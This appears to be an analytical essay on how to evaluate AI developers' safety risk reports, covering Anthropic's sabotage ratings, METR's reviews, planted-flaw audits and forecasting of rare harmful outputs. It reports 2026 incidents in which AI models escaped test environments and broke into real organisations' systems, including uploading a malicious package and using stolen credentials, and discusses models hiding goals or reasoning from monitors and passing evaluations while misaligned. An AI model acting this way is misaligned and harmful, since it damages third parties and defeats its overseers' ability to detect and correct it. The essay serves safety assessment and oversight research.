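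A model withheld from the public can still cause harm. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally, and many of the dangers in its risk reports, such as a model tampering with safety research, would arise inside the company. Outsiders can learn about that use only from what the company discloses.

### How much weight Anthropic gives to seeing no harm

In its risk reports, Anthropic uses the lack of warning signs that a model has dangerous goals as evidence of safety. This is more specific than the lack of a catastrophe so far, which Anthropic doesn't present as proof that its models are safe.

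In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions (actions that conflict with its developers' intentions) would contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. It gave four main reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, it seemed to have no consistent dangerous goals, it resembled earlier models, and the company had some monitoring and security. The company could not agree on a precise probability.

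Anthropic left most evidence from Opus 4's public use out of the pilot report because it wanted an argument it could reuse for similar models. It made an exception for evidence about whether its tests worked. If the tests had missed something important, models would probably have behaved in surprising ways after release. Earlier models had shown no clear change in behaviour between testing and use, which Anthropic said offered "some assurance". In a footnote, Anthropic noted that a model with dangerous goals would also produce a clean record if it were waiting for a better moment to act, but considered this implausible for models with Opus 4's abilities.

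Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that an internal team and METR both endorsed the rating but doubted some of the arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommends that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that finding none would be more convincing. METR also thought a model might hide bad goals without writing down any reasoning about them, and might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic assumed. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models.

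The review also led Anthropic to revise its initial claim to METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gave these ratings:

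| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that dangerously speeds up technology | Very low |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

As with the five invented models, every row has zero catastrophes, so the record can't show whether new weapons deserved the highest rating.

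On sabotage, the February report gives more weight to experience than the pilot did. Anthropic argues that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals. It had seen none, which suggested that its training methods don't usually produce such models. It also argues that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to differ much in this respect from its predecessor, Opus 4.5, because the two models were similar.

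Anthropic says this argument applies only when there is a recent model with similar training and abilities whose use the company has been able to observe. Even then, it could fail if somebody secretly corrupted the new model's training data, or if a model waited for months before acting, though Anthropic thinks some intermediate failure would probably reveal the second danger first. The company combines the argument with tests of Opus 4.6 and evidence that the model could not have fooled those tests, and says that none of the three is sufficient alone.

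We can work out how strong the argument from missing warning signs is. Let *d* be the chance that a model with dangerous goals would have given a sign that somebody noticed, and *f* the chance that a harmless model would have given a similar sign. Seeing no sign then favours the harmless explanation by a likelihood ratio of

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

If *f* is close to zero and *d* is 90%, the ratio is 10 to 1. If *d* is 50%, the ratio is 2 to 1, and if the model waits well enough that *d* is zero, the record is no evidence. More conversations without a warning sign strengthen the evidence only if they raise *d*. A developer with millions of conversations that nobody checks has a long record but a low *d*, which is why METR's advice to look for incidents more actively matters.

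### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents (copies of a model working without supervision) had joined the attack.

Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

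In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, and an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts. An early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for the January case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

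These incidents show that *d* was lower than it might have seemed, at least for this kind of behaviour. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, the earliest of the three cases disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the January case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million more closely, without finding another case as severe.

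When Anthropic wrote the February report, it did not know about the January case, in which an early version of the model it was assessing had broken into real systems. The case shows that a company can sincerely describe a record as clean when it isn't. It doesn't refute the report's argument, which concerned consistent dangerous goals and relied on earlier models.

### Did the ratings fail?

Before the disclosures, Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Both ratings were about the risk of catastrophe, not of break-ins. No catastrophe happened, so the incidents don't contradict them.

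The assessments behind the ratings did include claims about ordinary behaviour, and these had mixed success. Before Opus 4.6 was released, testers found it "overly agentic" at times, and in rare cases it sent unauthorised emails or aggressively collected login tokens. The February report also assumed that the model might misbehave in rare, untested situations. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. The company had therefore identified the type of failure in advance, but not how severe it could be. In its later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic says that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

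Whether this counts as a failed assessment depends partly on how we classify the incidents. In July Anthropic called them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. That would make a badly configured test the main mistake, and the alignment ratings would hardly be involved. Anthropic later decided that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, which would mean the assessments had missed something they were supposed to find.

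The order of the ratings did slightly better than the assessments of severity. Anthropic had rated Mythos Preview riskier than earlier models, and Mythos 5, a later model in that line, produced the incident that worries the company most. But a random guess about which of two groups of models will behave worse is right half the time. The comparison also isn't fair unless both groups spent similar amounts of time in the faulty test environment.

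Comparisons between companies are even harder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If an assessor had ranked these four companies in the spring and put OpenAI and Anthropic at the top for danger, the July disclosures would have seemed to confirm the ranking. A random ranking would have put the same two at the top one time in six. And a company that searches 481 million transcripts will usually disclose more incidents than one that doesn't search, even if its own models are safer.

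We can't tell what a failed assessment implies about catastrophe until we say how the two are connected. In this invented example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that a company's assessments are reliable.

| | Assessments reliable | Assessments unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious incidents this year | 10% | 50% |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.01% | 1% |

The assessor's overall estimate is about 0.11% a year. Serious incidents would be evidence of unreliability by 5 to 1, which would lower confidence in the assessments from 90% to 64% and raise the estimate to about 0.36%. A quiet year would raise confidence to 94% and lower the estimate to about 0.07%. Incidents would therefore change the estimate more than a quiet year, but a catastrophe would still be unlikely. Neither result would change the estimate if the assessor thought the yearly chance of catastrophe was the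 same whether or not the assessments were reliable.

Anthropic responded similarly, raising its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August report. According to The Next Web, the company cited the incidents but added that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Raising the rating is reasonable under Ord and colleagues' formula, since the incidents could make it more likely that those arguments are flawed. Neither rating has a number attached, so nobody can check whether the company raised its estimate by a reasonable amount.

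The ratings may also measure slightly different things. The February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. According to thezvi, the August version excludes honest mistakes and focuses on intentional harm, although much of the damage in the OpenAI case was incidental. Excluded incidents can't count against a rating, however many happen, so anyone comparing ratings over time has to check whether the definitions have changed.

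### Running an incident again

After an incident with an AI model, researchers can restore the situation and run the model again to gather evidence about how close the incident came to being worse.

Anthropic did this with three of its cases. The internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 continued even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

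The company also built a simulated version of the faulty exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. This test provides a measurement that five clean records can't, and it clearly separates Mythos 5 from the newer models. The 30% is harder to interpret outside the laboratory, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

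In tests of its safeguards, Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. A separate set of classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions by its coding agents, would have blocked two. If the models had run the way customers normally use them, the record might well have shown no incidents, and the models' willingness to attack would have stayed hidden.

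None of this shows how likely such an incident is to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic found no coordination between copies of Claude, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Its sabotage scenarios would require these steps, among others, so their absence is mildly reassuring. But OpenAI's incident did involve coordination among hundreds of agents, and the February report had given limited opportunities for collusion as one reason for trusting Anthropic's tests. Agents that cooperate on an attack may not be able to cooperate in deceiving an assessor, but the report's assumption about collusion now needs more support than it did before July.

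### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Assessors can check a safety assessment without waiting for incidents by running it on a model with a known flaw. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease. If the assessment misses a dangerous flaw, a pass is weaker evidence that other models are safe.

Anthropic's 2025 report relies on two exercises of this kind. In one, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025, researchers used invented documents to teach a model about biases in the program that graded its answers, and trained it to exploit them. Three teams of auditors who could examine the model's internal workings and training data discovered this hidden objective, but a fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not. The other exercise, by Bricken and colleagues, tested automated auditors.

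The methods succeeded in both exercises, which Anthropic called "prima facie evidence" that its audit could find such behaviour. But two successes are a small sample, and at the 95% confidence level they rule out only detection rates below 22%. To show at that level that an assessment misses fewer than one flaw in ten, researchers would need to plant 29 flaws and find them all. For fewer than one in a hundred, they would need to plant and find about 300.

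METR had a more basic objection, which was that both exercises used the same kind of flaw, one that was broad, common and easy to trigger. METR was not surprised that auditors found it, especially those with access to the training data, and thought the result was weak evidence about whether auditors would find subtler or rarer flaws. More exercises with the same flaw would not address this objection.

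Planting a flaw may make it easier or harder to find. Anthropic reports that its researchers had to use heavy-handed training to give a model a consistent hidden goal, and then more training to stop it from readily confessing. The company takes this as some evidence that small accidents in its normal training are unlikely to produce a well-hidden goal. But the studies mostly used older and less capable models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4. A newer model might need less training to hide a goal.

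A later model-organism test, reported in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, was less encouraging. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi reads it as confirming that a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations with a fairly simple strategy, though thezvi still agreed with Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview itself. One such failure is more informative than either of the early successes, because it shows that a model can pass the tests and still be misaligned. It doesn't show how often training would produce a model that uses such a strategy.

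A good test should also include some models without a planted flaw. Auditors who know that a flaw exists can keep looking until they find it, and an assessment that flags every model will have a perfect detection rate. If an assessment flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, a sound model is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a flawed one (0.9 / 0.2), and a flawed model is 8 times as likely to be flagged as a sound one (0.8 / 0.1). If it flagged 80% of both, the result would provide no evidence about whether a model was flawed.

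Surveys can be checked in a similar way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* disputes how Anthropic supported its February rating for automated research. The company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's research had found that such surveys rarely get calibrated answers easily. Even if all 16 had agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A bigger survey would reduce that uncertainty but would not fix poor calibration. To test calibration, Anthropic could ask the same people to predict what a model will achieve on tasks next month and compare their predictions with the results.

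### Gaps that planted flaws don't reveal

Planting flaws mainly tests whether assessors can find a problem in situations they think to examine. The 2026 incidents arose in one they had not examined. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits.

More tests of the usual kind would probably not have helped. The three cases disclosed in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in Anthropic's first search. A thousand new runs drawn at random from the same mixture of exercises would have had a 96% chance of showing no break-in. The behaviour was rare because the situation that led to it was rare, and a handful of runs with Mythos 5 in the simulated version of the faulty exercise would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

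Anthropic has since added this situation to its tests. That improves the tests, but passing them will be weaker evidence of general safety than it looks, because developers now know what to fix. thezvi makes the same point about the eight routes to disaster that Anthropic analyses in its August report. A company's handling of eight known dangers is good evidence of how it would handle unknown ones only if it had not prepared for those eight in particular. In a fairer test, outsiders would invent new situations after the developer had finished its work and published its predictions.

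The February report includes one accidental test of this kind. An evaluation not designed to study alignment found mildly concerning behaviour in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic would not have expected from its main assessment, and the company reported this as a limitation. If Anthropic recorded every such surprise, along with the cases where its expectations proved correct, its assessments would begin to have a track record.

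### From thousands of queries to millions

A model can also pass a test because the test was too small. If a harmful answer appears once in a million queries, a trial of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it, but a popular product will produce it repeatedly. In 2024, Wu and Hilton looked for ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a method for forecasting harmful behaviour across large numbers of queries. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with a particular harmful behaviour. This probability can be far above zero for one query and tiny for another, even if the model answers both safely during the test. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and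 extrapolate to the number of queries expected after release.

Here is an invented example in which the largest probability grows tenfold whenever the number of queries does.

| Number of queries | Largest chance of a harmful answer to any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (measured) |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 (forecast) |

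An assessor who counted only harmful answers would probably have seen none in the first 10,000 queries. By the rule of three, the average risk per query could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so ten million queries might produce 3,000 harmful answers or none. The elicitation probabilities contain more information because they measure how close each safe answer came to being harmful. Analysts of reactor near misses use the failure rates of pumps and valves in the same way.

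Jones and colleagues found that their method could predict several undesirable behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Unlike a rating of catastrophic risk, these forecasts have been checked against results from the larger sets of queries. A developer that tests a thousand queries could use the method to forecast behaviour across a million, but a forecast for a billion would go a thousand times beyond the range they report.

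A forecast can also fail because people use the model differently from the testers. When Anthropic first studied how Opus 4 responded to simulated users with serious delusions, the model tended to contradict the delusions with sympathy, and the results were mostly encouraging. A larger study found that the model became less reliable as conversations went on. Testing many more short conversations might never have revealed this. Extrapolating from tests would also be misleading if a model could distinguish test queries from real ones and answered the test queries more carefully.

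Even a perfect forecast would give only the frequency of a behaviour. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from that frequency, an assessor must also estimate how often a harmful answer reaches someone able to act on it, and how often that person succeeds. For the most serious harms, there are no cases of either step to count.
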